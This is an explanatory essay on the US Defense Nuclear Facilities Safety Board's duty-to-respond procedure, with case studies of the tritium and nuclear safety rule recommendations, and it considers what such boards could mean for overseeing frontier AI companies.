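# Independent safety boards whose recommendations require a public agency response, and what they suggest for frontier AI

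## What an advisory safety board with a duty to respond is

On 26 January 2024 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a small US agency led by nuclear safety experts, recommended that the Department of Energy tighten its safety rules for moving radioactive material around its weapons sites. The Secretary of Energy, Jennifer Granholm, replied on 3 May, "I accept Recommendation 2023-1". *DOE Response to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Recommendation 2023-1* (2024), published in the government's official gazette, includes her letter.

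Granholm could refuse, but the law behind the Board requires the Secretary to state publicly and in writing whether she accepts or rejects each recommendation. An advisory safety board with a duty to respond is any body of outsiders with technical knowledge that examines a hazardous activity and proposes safety measures to the people who run or regulate it. Those people must reply, but they decide what to do. "Advise-and-respond model" is a short name for this arrangement.

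Congress created the Board in 1988. It monitors about 100 facilities at ten sites where the United States maintains its nuclear weapons and handles the waste from making them. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, the Board cannot write regulations for the Department or penalise it, but Congress wrote the law so that the Department could not easily dismiss the Board's advice.

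### What an outside safety body can do

Oversight bodies have a range of powers, and boards of this kind are near the weaker end. The weakest power is to publish findings. Sweden's Lagrådet, a council of senior judges, gives a public opinion on whether a proposed law is legally sound, but parliament may pass the law regardless. The next power up is to give advice that the recipient must answer, as the US nuclear safety board does. A power to delay is stronger, as under the old quarantine rules, when a ship whose cargo nobody could vouch for waited forty days outside the harbour. A veto lets its holder stop an activity until they agree to it, as when a bank supervisor blocks a dividend. The Swedish, harbour and banking examples come from *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the control of AI companies that borrows from much older institutions.

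One body can hold several of these powers. A bank supervisor may begin with a letter and end by withdrawing a licence, though most of its work involves milder measures such as letters.

Congress deliberately chose the nuclear board's place in this range. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Offenhauer 2009), a history the Library of Congress prepared under an agreement with the Board, traces the debate through the 1987 hearings. Other bills would have let a safety body set standards or shut down plants. Senator John Glenn's bill, which became the basis of the law, left those powers out, and under the final statute, nothing the Board does or fails to do in reviewing a new facility may delay or prevent its construction. Policymakers concerned with defence feared that a stronger body would hold up warhead production in the name of safety, and some spoke of "unilateral disarmament".

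Advice alone, however, had a poor record. Witnesses told Congress that officials had ignored a reactor safety committee that in the late 1950s called containment domes "essential" at the N-reactor, one of the government's weapons-complex reactors. The Trumble report of 1966 called for major safety reforms, and officials kept it secret for 21 years.

### The terms, followed through one case

A *recommendation* is a board's formal written proposal that a named recipient take a specific safety action. GAO reports that in the 2024 case the Board had found that Los Alamos National Laboratory was not analysing accidents such as a vehicle crashing off a steep cliff. The Board asked for changes both at the laboratory and in the Department's general rules. The *recipient* is the official, agency or company the recommendation addresses, in this case Granholm. The *duty to respond* requires the recipient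 to answer, usually in writing, in public and by a deadline.

*Acceptance* is the recipient's statement that it agrees with a recommendation. It does not show that anyone has acted, or always that the recipient agrees. For example, the Board asked the Department of Energy for an independent analysis of what caused the safety problems, including the Department's own part in them. The Department wrote that it accepted this item, but in its answer it promised only to identify and carry out corrective actions after a separate review, and did not mention the independent analysis.

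*Implementation* means completing the recommended action. Granholm sent the Board a plan on 7 October 2024, and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2024) judged in a letter of 20 December that the plan, overall, matched her acceptance. Nearly eleven months after the recommendation, the formal process had reached only the planning stage. The U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023) treats acceptance, plan and completion as separate steps, each with its own time limit.

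An *access right* is a board's legal right to the sites, staff and information it needs for its reviews. The nuclear board's statute entitles it to "prompt and unfettered access". Without this right, a board can comment only on what the recipient chooses to show it.

### Why an obligation to answer might change a decision

The recipient keeps the decision, so a duty to respond can only work by influencing the people who decide. It does this first by putting names on record. Advice that nobody has to answer can stop with an official too junior to act on it, but a recommendation to the Secretary requires someone with authority to take a signed position. Granholm's letter also named the manager responsible for the follow-up, Gregory Hatchett of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department that runs the weapons programme. Both names would therefore be on file if a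 truck did go off the cliff.

An agency that refuses a recommendation has to give reasons, and its staff may discover while looking for them that they are poor. In 2019 the Department of Energy turned down a recommendation about its plants in South Carolina that handle tritium, a form of hydrogen that increases the yield of warheads. Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, who headed the nuclear security administration, had to explain in *DOE Response to Recommendation 2019-2 of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2019) what the Department was already doing and why that was enough. The reply included claims that outsiders can check, such as a forecast that a new safety analysis would be approved within the year.

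The exchange also leaves a record that Congress and the press can use. A Secretary whose final decision is to reject a recommendation must send the reasons to several congressional committees, including those that control the Department's funding, and reporters can read the same text. In 1987 the Department's under secretary, Joseph Salgado, rested its case on this public scrutiny, which he said was enough to make a Secretary take the Board seriously; earlier panels had failed because the Department could ignore them without consequence. Glenn was less sure, because much of what the Board and the Department had to discuss was secret. He wanted the President to review rejections so that a Secretary's refusal would not end the matter. Congress gave the President the decision only where the Board sees an imminent or severe threat, and it exempted classified information from publication, so Glenn's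 concern still applies to whatever the public cannot read.

The Trumble report could stay hidden for two decades partly because nobody had a deadline for replying to it. When there is a deadline, even a journalist who doesn't understand plutonium chemistry can report that an agency missed it.

### Why it might change nothing

The opposing view is that recipients can easily meet this duty while carrying on as before. Departments and companies employ skilled letter writers, who can thank the board, agree with it in general terms and describe existing work as the remedy. Replying may even help the recipient, because a decision looks sounder after expert review, even if the review changed nothing.

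Rosenbacke and colleagues give a theoretical basis for this objection. They distinguish answerability, the obligation to explain oneself, from the possibility of consequences when the explanation is bad, and they argue that a warning has little force if recipients know that no order will ever follow. They also argue that organisations often adopt structures that earn them legitimacy without changing what they do in practice. They would like AI companies to explain publicly who can stop a dangerous project, but they expect that every company will express support, most will publish something, much of it will be impossible to check, and the market will conclude that somebody is dealing with the problem. Even so, they propose a body with no power to stop anything, whose job would be to make "going ahead without an answer visible". Their plan has three stages. Companies first publish their answers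 on their own. The body then starts work alongside a contract that lets an outsider stop certain steps, such as the release of a model. A law follows in the third stage.

Psychological research partly supports the sceptics. Philip Tetlock, who has studied accountability for decades, told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of it do not improve judgement. He said it helps when people answer to an audience they respect, do not know that audience's views, and are under no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. The recipient of a safety recommendation usually knows what the board thinks and may have spent years and a great deal of money on the disputed design, so it is easier to voice agreement or defend the old decision harder.

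The experiment in *Do the Right Thing* put working staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability could lead them to stress what was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. A company replying to a safety board also answers to investors and customers, and may write its reply to suit them.

These findings are evidence against the idea that drafting a reply improves officials' thinking. They are less relevant to whether officials act differently because they fear what the public record will show, which is the effect the advise-and-respond model mostly relies on.

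### When a board disciplines a recipient

A board disciplines a recipient when the recipient acts differently than it would have without the board. Acceptance of recommendations alone is weak evidence that this has happened. Offenhauer records that in the nuclear board's first two decades, the secretaries accepted every formal recommendation and drew up a plan for each. The same record could have resulted if the Board had proposed only what the Department was ready to do.

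The timing of an action does not reliably show whether the Board prompted it. The Department's reply of May 2024 mentions that its Los Alamos office had approved a revised safety document for transport on 10 August 2023, more than five months before the Board issued its recommendation. Although the date suggests the revision would have happened anyway, it may have been a response to the Board, which had already written to the Department about transport safety, as the recommendation notes.

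We cannot observe what would have happened in these years without the Board. Better evidence of a board's influence comes from cases in which a recipient changed its announced plans after the advice or provided funding it had earlier refused, and from periods when a board could not function. Even when a recipient changes its conduct, safety may not improve. A board could press for expensive work on a minor hazard, as critics of Glenn's bill feared in 1987.

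### AI companies and their regulators as recipients

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their regulators, such as the European Commission's AI Office, are the public bodies that write or enforce rules for them. At the weapons plants, the Energy Secretary is both "operator and regulator", according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Our Mission and History*, so a letter to the Secretary reaches both. In AI, different organisations hold the two roles, and a board could write to either.

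The company is the obvious choice for who must respond, because it decides what to train and when to release it. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that outsiders at most AI laboratories can currently ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. OpenAI already has an internal version of this arrangement, although its advisers are OpenAI leaders. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's rules, under which a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, management approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

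Even a regulator with much greater power could still need somebody to question how it uses that power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that regulators might in time decide, based on independent tests, whether a high-risk model may be deployed, which would amount to a veto. But regulators can leave such powers unused. FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, had voiced concerns about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but according to Rosenbacke and colleagues it never used the strongest one before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. If FINMA had been required to respond publicly to an outside board, it would have had to explain that restraint while the bank was still open.

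## How the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's recommendations work

From the Second World War until the late 1980s, the Department of Energy and its predecessor agencies ran the American nuclear weapons plants and decided whether they were safe. Commercial power reactors had an outside regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but the weapons reactors had none.

In 1985, Senator Glenn began investigating the Fernald uranium works in his home state of Ohio. Offenhauer reports that the hearings revealed that more than 230 tons of radioactive material had leaked into a river valley over three decades. Nobody could account for another 337 tons of uranium hexafluoride. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 then drew attention to the Department's reactors. Four reactors at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina had run since 1979 at power levels well above what their emergency cooling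 could have handled in an accident. The Department began to reduce the power only in late 1986, after a study by the National Academy of Sciences and questions from a Senate committee. Witnesses agreed that the cause was managers measuring performance by production.

By May 1987 even the Department conceded that it needed permanent outside oversight. Congress spent the next year and a half arguing about how much power the overseer should have.

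### Why Congress chose an adviser

One House bill would have given the weapons sites to the NRC, but NRC representatives objected. They said that the agency lacked the resources, that production reactors differed from the ones it knew, and that it had no experience with weapons work. They also wanted to keep civilian and military uses of atomic energy separate. Representative Norman Dicks of Washington, whose state had the Hanford plutonium site, wanted to give the power to suspend operations to a single administrator instead of a board.

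Defence officials thought that even Glenn's advisory board went too far. Weapons production had nearly collapsed by late 1987. The Savannah River reactors could not run at full power, and they were the country's only source of tritium, which must be replaced regularly in warheads because it decays by about 5 percent a year. The Department also had to decide whether to repair or replace old plants, and it feared that a board with unrestricted powers would in effect make that decision by demanding one upgrade after another. The Senate Armed Services Committee also worried that groups hostile to weapons production would sue to make the board use its full powers.

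The final law reflects these concerns. The Board's standard is "adequate protection" of public health and safety, which does not mean zero risk. The committee took this standard from the NRC's rules for commercial plants. The Board must consider whether its proposals are technically and economically feasible, and since 2013 it must also assess the risk wherever it has enough data. Glenn's side got more of what it wanted on independence. Energy Secretary John Herrington had wanted to appoint the members himself, but the President nominates all five and the Senate confirms them. Members may not have a significant financial relationship with the Department or its contractors.

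President Reagan signed the law on 29 September 1988. To reassure those who wanted a stronger body, it required the Board to report after five years on whether it needed more authority, such as enforcement powers. The Board still has no enforcement powers, although part of the case against a regulator soon ceased to apply. After the Cold War ended, the Department could recover tritium from retired warheads and had no immediate need to make more.

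When two organisations and an individual sought to read the Board's records and attend its meetings, the Board argued that it was only an adviser and therefore not an "agency" under the open-government laws. The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed. In *Energy Research Foundation v. Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, Judge Randolph (1990) accepted that the Board cannot enforce its recommendations, but found that it does "considerably more than merely offer advice". He wrote that it has full powers of investigation and "forces public decisions about health and safety".

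### From draft to finished work

Section 2286d of the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* sets out how the Board forces those decisions. The Board first sends the Secretary a draft recommendation, with its findings and supporting data, at least 30 days before the final version. Congress added this stage in 2013. The Secretary may comment within 30 days, or longer if the Board allows it. The Department of Energy's *Desk Reference Supporting DOE Order 140.1A* (2024), a guide for staff who deal with the Board, advises them to check the draft's facts and the Board's legal authority, and not to say yet whether the Department will accept the recommendation. The Board then votes to amend the draft, issue it unchanged, or drop it.

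The public sees none of this while it is happening. In 1992 the same appeals court allowed the Board to close the parts of its meetings where members discuss recommendations. The law requires publication after the Secretary has received a recommendation, and Buckley (1992), in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, read "after" as "only after". Judge Stephen Williams dissented because he could not see how a requirement to publish something widely banned disclosing it earlier. The draft stage came after the ruling, and together they give the Department a private opportunity to talk the Board out of a recommendation. If the Board goes ahead, it must also publish the Department's comments, but Section 2286d contains no such requirement for a draft that the Board abandons.

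Once the Secretary has the final recommendation, the Board must promptly publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, and invite public comment for 30 days. The notice for the Board's *Recommendation 2020-01*, on the Department's nuclear safety rules, included the recommendation and the correspondence between the two agencies. The Board sends the comments to the Secretary, but the statutory section does not require anyone to answer them.

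The Secretary has 45 days from publication to tell the Board in writing whether the Department accepts or rejects the recommendation, in whole or in part, and what it will do. The Board can extend this deadline by up to 45 days. When Secretary Dan Brouillette asked for the full extension on 27 April 2020, the Board's chairman granted it the next day, according to ExchangeMonitor (2020), a trade publication. The Secretary's response also goes into the Federal Register, and the public then has another 30 days to comment on it.

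If the Secretary rejects any part of a recommendation, the Board must reaffirm or revise it. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision. The Department publishes that decision with its reasons and reports it to six congressional committees, three in each house, and the procedure ends there if the Secretary has refused again.

The Department must send the Board an implementation plan for whatever the Secretary accepts within 90 days of publishing the decision. The Secretary can take 45 more days without the Board's permission, but must explain the delay to the Board and the six committees. According to the Department's guide, no law requires the Board to approve the plan. But the Board has published six criteria for judging plans, including whether a plan covers the whole recommendation and whether it defines results that would show the problem had been solved.

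The Board's disapproval had some effect in its early years. The Department wrote five versions of its plan for Recommendation 90-2, on safety standards, over 51 months before the Board was satisfied. The Department does not publish its plans in the Federal Register, according to its guide, and section 2286d does not require it to, although Offenhauer writes that plans must appear there. Anyone following an accepted recommendation has to look for the plan in the two agencies' correspondence, which the Board releases.

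The Department must finish the work within a year of sending the plan, or tell the committees why it needs longer and when it will finish. In 2014, for example, it accepted a recommendation on emergency preparedness, which the Board had made partly because of a truck fire and a radioactive release at a waste site that year. Jacobson and Fletcher (2014) reported in *DOE Accepts DNFSB Recommendation on Emergency Response, But Implementation Will Take Longer* that the Department warned in the same reply that one year would not be enough. The Secretary can also change the commitments and dates in a plan by reissuing it.

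### How long the procedure takes

The table adds up the time limits in days. The middle column assumes that the Secretary first rejects a recommendation and then agrees to carry it out.

| Step | Accepted at once | Rejected at first | Rejected at first, with both extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary comments on the draft | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Secretary accepts or rejects | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| Secretary makes a final decision | – | 30 | 30 |
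| Department sends its plan | 90 | 90 | 135 |
| Department completes the work | 365 | 365 | 365 |
| **Total** | **530** | **560** | **650** |

These totals exclude every step that has no fixed length. The Board has no deadline for drafting a recommendation, finalizing it or answering a rejection, and it can give the Secretary any amount of extra time to comment on the draft. Publication delays also add time, because the deadlines for the Secretary's response and the Department's plan start only when the relevant notice is published. For example, the Department of Energy's *DOE Final Decision in Response to Recommendation 2010-1* (2011) appeared in the Federal Register on 28 June 2011, about a month after the Secretary made the decision, and that month did not count against the 90 days for the plan.

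Granholm accepted the transport recommendation in 2024 and sent the plan 255 days after the Board issued the recommendation. The basic limits for her response and the plan total 135 days, or 225 with both extensions, and waiting for publication may explain the remainder. Older cases took much longer. The Board made a recommendation on stabilising nuclear materials in early 2000 and, according to Fletcher, approved the Department's plan for it in 2006.

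The deadlines are therefore much stricter for responding to a recommendation than for carrying it out. The Secretary must take a position within 90 days of publication, but the work can continue for years as long as the Department keeps Congress informed.

### The exceptions

When the Board finds an "imminent or severe threat" to public health and safety, it can send its recommendation to the Energy Secretary and the President at the same time, with a copy to the Secretary of Defense. The Energy Secretary advises the President, who decides whether to accept it. The Board then publishes the recommendation and sends it to the six committees, and the President must give them the decision and the reasons for it. The Senate committee that shaped the law had in mind cases like the Savannah River reactors running at excessive power.

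This route skips the draft and the public comment, which saves at least a month. The Board and the President must inform others "promptly", but the section sets no number of days for the President's decision and no deadline at all for the Energy Secretary's advice.

Another exception applies after a Secretary has accepted a recommendation. If the Secretary determines that the work is impracticable because of the budget, or that it would interfere with meeting the year's requirements for the nuclear stockpile, the Department can send the President and the committees a written report saying so instead of finishing on time. Congress intended the President to be able to review this decision, but the section does not require the President to approve it. An accepted recommendation can therefore lapse for the same reasons that worried defence officials in 1987.

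The last exception, for secrecy, covers classified information and some unclassified material about nuclear facilities that the Secretary can restrict. The Secretary must still answer the Board.

### When the answer is late

Section 2286d sets no penalty if the Department answers late or not at all. Silence does not count as acceptance, and the plant keeps running. In September 2019 the Board was pressing the Department to formally accept or reject its safety recommendations for Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles warheads. ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB Demands DOE Formally Accept or Reject Pantex Safety Recommendations* (2019) reported that the Department had until late that month to answer. If the Department had missed that deadline, the Board could have written again, complained to Congress or told the press.

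The Board can subpoena witnesses and documents under the law reprinted in its *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2023). If someone refuses, the Board can go to court, which can order compliance and punish further refusal as contempt. The Board did not use its subpoena power in its early years, when it preferred to get information by asking. The law offers no comparable way to make the Secretary reply to a recommendation on time.

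### Letters, inspectors and weekly reports

Formal recommendations have long been a small part of the Board's work. Before 1995 it issued 31, along with 17 letters containing a *reporting requirement*, an order to the Secretary to supply information. From 1995 through 2002 it issued 14 recommendations but 72 such letters. The Board explained that recommendations had worked best for broad problems affecting much of the weapons complex, while reporting requirements brought quicker answers on important safety issues.

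Reporting requirements are binding, unlike recommendations. The Board normally sets the date for the reply and can demand classified information. It cannot use a reporting requirement to make the Department of Energy change anything, but it can make officials defend an assumption before they rely on it. GAO describes a case in which the designers of a new plutonium plant at Savannah River assumed that workers would notice a spill or fire with their own senses and leave before receiving any radiation. The Board pointed out that the designs of the Department's other plutonium plants did not rely on this assumption, and it required a written report and a briefing. In fiscal year 2024 the Board sent 20 letters with technical reports attached, and ten of the letters contained a reporting requirement.

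Much of the Board's remaining influence comes through conversation. Its engineers talk regularly with the Department's staff and contractors, who often fix a problem before anyone drafts a recommendation. The Board's second annual report called this a "very productive and efficient means" of achieving change. Some observers objected at the time that the public might never learn of problems settled this way, since the publication rules do not cover informal advice. Informal advice also makes the Board's effect harder to measure, because a count of recommendations leaves out problems that were fixed without one.

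Resident inspectors partly answer the objection about secrecy. They are Board employees who watch daily operations on site at Hanford, Los Alamos, Pantex, Savannah River and Oak Ridge. Sosson (2026), an Energy Department official, calls them the Board's "eyes and ears" in the presentation *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*. They write weekly reports, engineers responsible for the other five sites write monthly ones, and the Board puts both online. Reporters read them, and ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP experienced two ‘near misses’ in August, DNFSB says* (2026) drew on a September staff report about two narrowly avoided accidents at the Department's underground waste site in New Mexico.

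Workers and neighbours of the plants also give the Board information. On early site visits, Board members told people who they were and what they were looking for, and offered private meetings to anyone who did not want to speak publicly. At Rocky Flats, a plutonium plant in Colorado, they rented a meeting room in their hotel, and so many people came that some had to stand. The Board still has a programme for safety concerns from employees, contractors and the public.

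The Board can also go directly to Congress, and must report to it every year on unresolved safety problems. In the summer of 2026, it warned Congress about a June fire at Los Alamos in a glove box, a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves for handling plutonium. According to *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* (Horwath, 2026), the Board counted it as the fourth preventable fire of this kind since 2023. Most glove boxes in the building lacked the automatic fire suppression that the rules require.

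All of these methods depend on what the Board's staff can see. The Department typically gives them more than 3,000 documents a year, but that summer the chair also told Congress that the Board could not get unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous activities or operational databases (Neugeboren, 2026, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*).

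## Two recommendations the Energy Secretary rejected

The Board has issued about 60 recommendations since 1990, most of them by 2002. The Department of Energy's online list, *Recommendation Documents*, includes only four after 2015: two from 2019, one from 2020 and one from 2023.

Energy Secretaries have accepted the great majority of the board's recommendations. Offenhauer recorded an unbroken run of acceptances, which ended in 2011 when the Department began rejecting parts of recommendations. The Department has rejected only one recommendation outright, in 2019, concerning the tritium plants at Savannah River. SRS Watch, a South Carolina watchdog group, called this the Department's first rejection at the time, which is correct only if partial rejections do not count.

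The Department described its 2011 answer to Recommendation 2010-1 and its 2020 answer to Recommendation 2020-1 as partial acceptances. A later Secretary accepted Recommendation 2020-1. Other answers are harder to classify. In 2011 the Board considered that the Department had rejected two parts of a recommendation on a waste treatment plant at Hanford. The Department replied that it had not yet decided whether one part, extra large-scale testing, was necessary. On the other part, it said the two agencies still had to agree on a definition of a representative waste sample.

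### The first partial refusal

Recommendation 2010-1 concerned how the Department decides whether a plant is safe enough for its neighbours. The Department's analysts estimate the radiation dose that a person at the site boundary would receive in a severe accident if no safety equipment worked. They compare this dose with a guideline of 25 rem (a rem is a unit of radiation dose) to decide whether the plant needs equipment of the highest safety grade. The Board wanted the Department to affirm that this method is mandatory and to write the underlying standard into its nuclear safety rule.

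Secretary Steven Chu answered in February 2011 (Federal Register 2011). He agreed with the aim but declined to carry out three items as written. Two would have decided in advance the outcome of revisions that the Department had not finished. He thought the third implied numerical risk calculations that the Department did not use for such decisions. The Board replied in April that it had not meant to require those calculations, and that the Department had some freedom in how it carried out the rest.

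Chu answered 30 days later, on the last day the law allowed. He made his February answer final, but wrote that the Department's plan would meet the Board's underlying safety aims. Formally, he had still rejected part of the recommendation. But his objections were specific enough for the Board to respond to, and the exchange removed much of the disagreement.

### The tritium accident the Board feared

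The Board's *Recommendation 2019-2 to the Secretary of Energy* (2019) is about the buildings at Savannah River where workers process and store tritium. The Board feared a large fire, an explosion or a load dropped from a crane. Tritium gas does little harm because the body does not retain it, but if the gas burns, it becomes radioactive water vapour, which people absorb through their lungs and skin. The vapour gives a dose 15,000 to 20,000 times higher than the same amount of gas. Much of that dose arrives within hours or days, fast enough to cause acute radiation sickness or death.

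Hundreds of people work in the surrounding area, and a training building with a cafeteria stands about 300 metres from the plants.

The site's own safety analyses class several of these accidents as "unlikely", which the Department defines as a yearly probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. If the yearly probability is *p*, the chance of at least one such accident in 50 years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^50, which ranges from 0.5 percent to about 40 percent. The Board acknowledged that it lacked the data for a precise estimate. It based its case on the number of people who might be hurt, combined with a probability that nobody could show to be negligible.

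It asked the Department to reduce the danger soon, for example by keeping less tritium in the buildings or fewer people near them, and then to install lasting controls that would bring the possible doses down to acceptably low levels. It also asked the Department to check in the meantime whether the site and the local hospitals could handle a large number of contaminated people.

The Board had been warning about this danger since 1992. It said the Department's early improvements had lapsed or proved ineffective by 1999, and that the Department had weakened another set by 2011. That year the Department promised a new safety analysis, but its contractor did not submit one until July 2017. The Board said it was now making a formal recommendation so that the Department would act promptly and the improvements would last.

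### Why the Department refused

Lisa Gordon-Hagerty of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) answered for the Secretary on 10 September 2019. In her letter, published by the Department of Energy, she wrote that the Department had already cut tritium quantities and that the new safety analysis was nearly finished. She added that the planned Tritium Finishing Facility would replace an old building and withstand earthquakes, and that emergency teams at the plants ran about 50 drills a year. She argued that any further action in response to the Board would duplicate and slow this work.

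The Department also thought the Board's accident scenario was too pessimistic. The analysis assumed that all the tritium in several buildings escaped within 20 minutes and that nobody took shelter or received help. Even under those assumptions, the calculated dose to the public stayed below the Department's guideline.

In this calculation, "the public" means people outside the site, but the Board was mainly worried about workers. According to *DOE Report to Congress Steers Clear of DNFSB Battle* (Leone, 2020), the Board feared that the Department had refused because most of the likely victims were its own employees or contractors. The Department denied that this was the reason. The two agencies disagreed about whether the Board's recommendations could cover these workers.

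The Board reaffirmed the recommendation unchanged on 5 December, and Gordon-Hagerty rejected it again on 3 January 2020. NNSA published the notice of that final decision, *Notice of Availability of the Report* (2020), on 11 June, exactly a year after the Board had issued the recommendation. In it the Department criticised the Board for offering no new substantive information, but the Department's own reasons were largely the ones it had given in September 2019.

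The Board's engineers had finished checking those reasons two weeks before the notice appeared. The Board's *Staff Evaluation of NNSA's Proposed and Ongoing Actions for Improving Safety* (2020) found that the cut in tritium quantities dated from 2011. It had lowered the maximum the plants were allowed to hold, but the Department had made no deliberate effort to reduce what they actually held. The Department had approved the new safety analysis in December 2019, as Gordon-Hagerty had forecast, but the contractor did not expect to implement it until 2025. Even then, the calculated doses to nearby workers in several accidents would be almost 100 times the Department's guideline. The calculated dose to the public would be within 20 percent of the off-site guideline.

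The planned building was about ten years away and would not replace the plants that held most of the readily dispersible tritium. None of the drills had tested a release large enough to threaten the more than 1,000 workers in the area.

When the Board's staff checked Gordon-Hagerty's reasons, the most important ones turned out to be weak. The staff were defending their own agency's recommendation, and they acknowledged that they and NNSA saw the risk very differently. They accepted that the accident analysis was cautious, but found it no more cautious than the Department required elsewhere. But their points about dates and quantities are harder to dismiss as differences of judgement, because they came from the contractor's procedures and schedules.

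### Annual reports instead of a plan

The Department could now ignore the recommendation without breaking the law. The Department of Energy (2026) must report to Congress each year on its plans for recommendations it has accepted, but it had no such plan for this one. The Board (2023) therefore imposed a reporting requirement in a letter of 4 October 2023, asking for a report and a briefing on the tritium plants within six months and every year after that.

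The letter described "limited improvements to date". Contractors had identified six possible upgrades, including earthquake-resistant sprinklers and systems to confine leaking tritium, but planned to finish them between 2031 and 2043. NNSA had put the Tritium Finishing Facility on hold. Emergency staff had still not practised for the kind of accident the Board feared. The Board also conceded to the Department that no simple measure short of building a new tritium complex would solve the problem, and that the possible dose to workers might never fall below 100 rem.

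NNSA sent its first report on time, in March 2024. The second, *Annual Report on Ongoing Initiatives to Address the Progress and Status* (2025), arrived about a month late, in May 2025. The new safety analysis had finally taken effect in October 2024. It brought a protected fire damper for the main storage vault and stricter rules on combustible material and heavy lifts. NNSA now expected the sprinklers in 2037 and the new building in 2035, because it had moved money and staff to plutonium and uranium projects. It had paused one of the six upgrades and dropped two others, which it said would do little to reduce doses to workers.

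It is hard to credit the Board with the improvements that did happen. In 2017, two years before the recommendation, NNSA had already told its contractor to find ways to reduce worker doses. The emergency programme improved partly because NNSA's field office wrote a letter of concern in August 2023. The clearest response to the Board may be a mass-casualty drill that the plants held in May 2024, although the simulated accident did not produce enough victims to overwhelm the site's own services.

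The reports did create a public record of delays. In 2019 Gordon-Hagerty cited the new building as a reason no recommendation was needed. When NNSA later paused the project, it broke no commitment to the Board, because it had made none. Accepting the recommendation would not have guaranteed the money, but it would have required the Department to write a plan with dates and explain any long delay to six congressional committees.

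The report due on 4 April 2026 did not arrive.

### A recommendation about a rule still being written

The dispute over Recommendation 2020-1 began in August 2018, when the Department proposed amendments to its nuclear safety rule, which binds the contractors who run its plants. One amendment would end the requirement that the Department approve an updated safety analysis for each plant every year. The Board sent comments that October and received no formal answer. On 21 February 2020 it made a formal recommendation, which the Secretary had to answer.

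Secretary Dan Brouillette replied on 11 June. The Department of Energy's *DOE Response to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Recommendation 2020-1* (2020) divides the Board's proposals into eleven items. Brouillette partly accepted three, including one on ageing buildings, and refused eight. He refused five because the Department was still considering those subjects in its rulemaking, and the other three because their subjects were outside that rulemaking. Together, these two reasons cover every possible change to the rule, so the Department could use them to refuse any change, whatever its merits.

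The Department did argue some points on their merits. On the annual approvals, it pointed out that contractors already needed its permission before taking any action that raised a new safety question, so the yearly approval made them submit the same changes twice. But the Board had also asked the Department to formally approve a contractor's case for keeping a plant running after someone finds a possible flaw in the plant's safety analysis. The Department did not say whether this would make the plants safer. It wrote only that the topic was out of scope, and promised to analyse later whether the rule needed more changes.

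The Board (2020) complained on 25 September that the Department had rejected these items "without providing a substantive technical basis or analysis". The complaint is overstated for the annual approvals but fair for the items the Department called out of scope. The Board added that no law prevents an agency from giving a technical answer while a rulemaking is open. An agency has good reason not to promise a result before considering public comments, but it can still say whether it thinks a proposal is technically sound, and that answer is most useful before the rule is final.

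The Department's final rule, published on 19 October 2020, ended the annual approvals. The law did not require the Department to wait for the Board's reply, and the Board did not reaffirm its recommendation until 1 June 2021, almost a year after the refusal. By then the Board could no longer ask the Department to keep the annual approvals. Its revised recommendation had thirteen items, including requests for periodic reviews of safety analyses and an independent study of why the annual process had worked badly.

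### What the new Secretary accepted

The revised version went to Jennifer Granholm, the new Secretary in a new administration, who accepted it on 8 September 2021. Her letter is in the Department of Energy's *Report on the Secretary of Energy's Final Decision* (2021), which went to Congress that October.

The Department's technical opinion had hardly changed. Granholm accepted the recommendation but wrote that the existing rules, as amended in 2020, already gave adequate protection. She agreed to the independent study of the yearly process that the Board wanted, but not that there had been a safety problem. She accepted three items about changing the rule itself on the understanding that the Department could not commit to any particular outcome. The Board (2021) welcomed her decision but noted that some of the answers "do not fully embrace" what it had recommended.

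The change in the Department's response mattered least for defence in depth, the principle that a plant should have several layers of protection in case one fails. The Board wanted the rule to require defence in depth. In 2020 Brouillette refused, but promised an analysis of whether the Department should propose further changes to the rule. In 2021 Granholm accepted and promised the same analysis in almost the same words.

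On other subjects, her acceptance committed the Department to more than Brouillette had. Its plan included a new order, binding on contractors, that would turn existing guidance on safety analysis into requirements. Brouillette had promised only to evaluate whether such improvements were necessary.

### The deadlines, and what the Department delivered

The Department of Energy's *Recommendation 2020-1, Nuclear Safety Requirements* lists letters and notices with their dates, so readers can compare the procedure with the law. The table makes this comparison for both recommendations.

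| Step | Time limit | Tritium plants (2019-2) | Nuclear safety rule (2020-1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary's first answer, from publication | 45 days, or 90 with an extension | 83 days | 90 days |
| Board reaffirms or revises | None | 86 days | 355 days |
| Secretary's final decision | 30 days | 29 days | 99 days |
| Department's plan, from publication of the decision | 90 days, or 135 with an extension | No plan | 220 days |
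| Department completes the work | One year, or longer with an explanation to Congress | No plan | Unfinished after four years |

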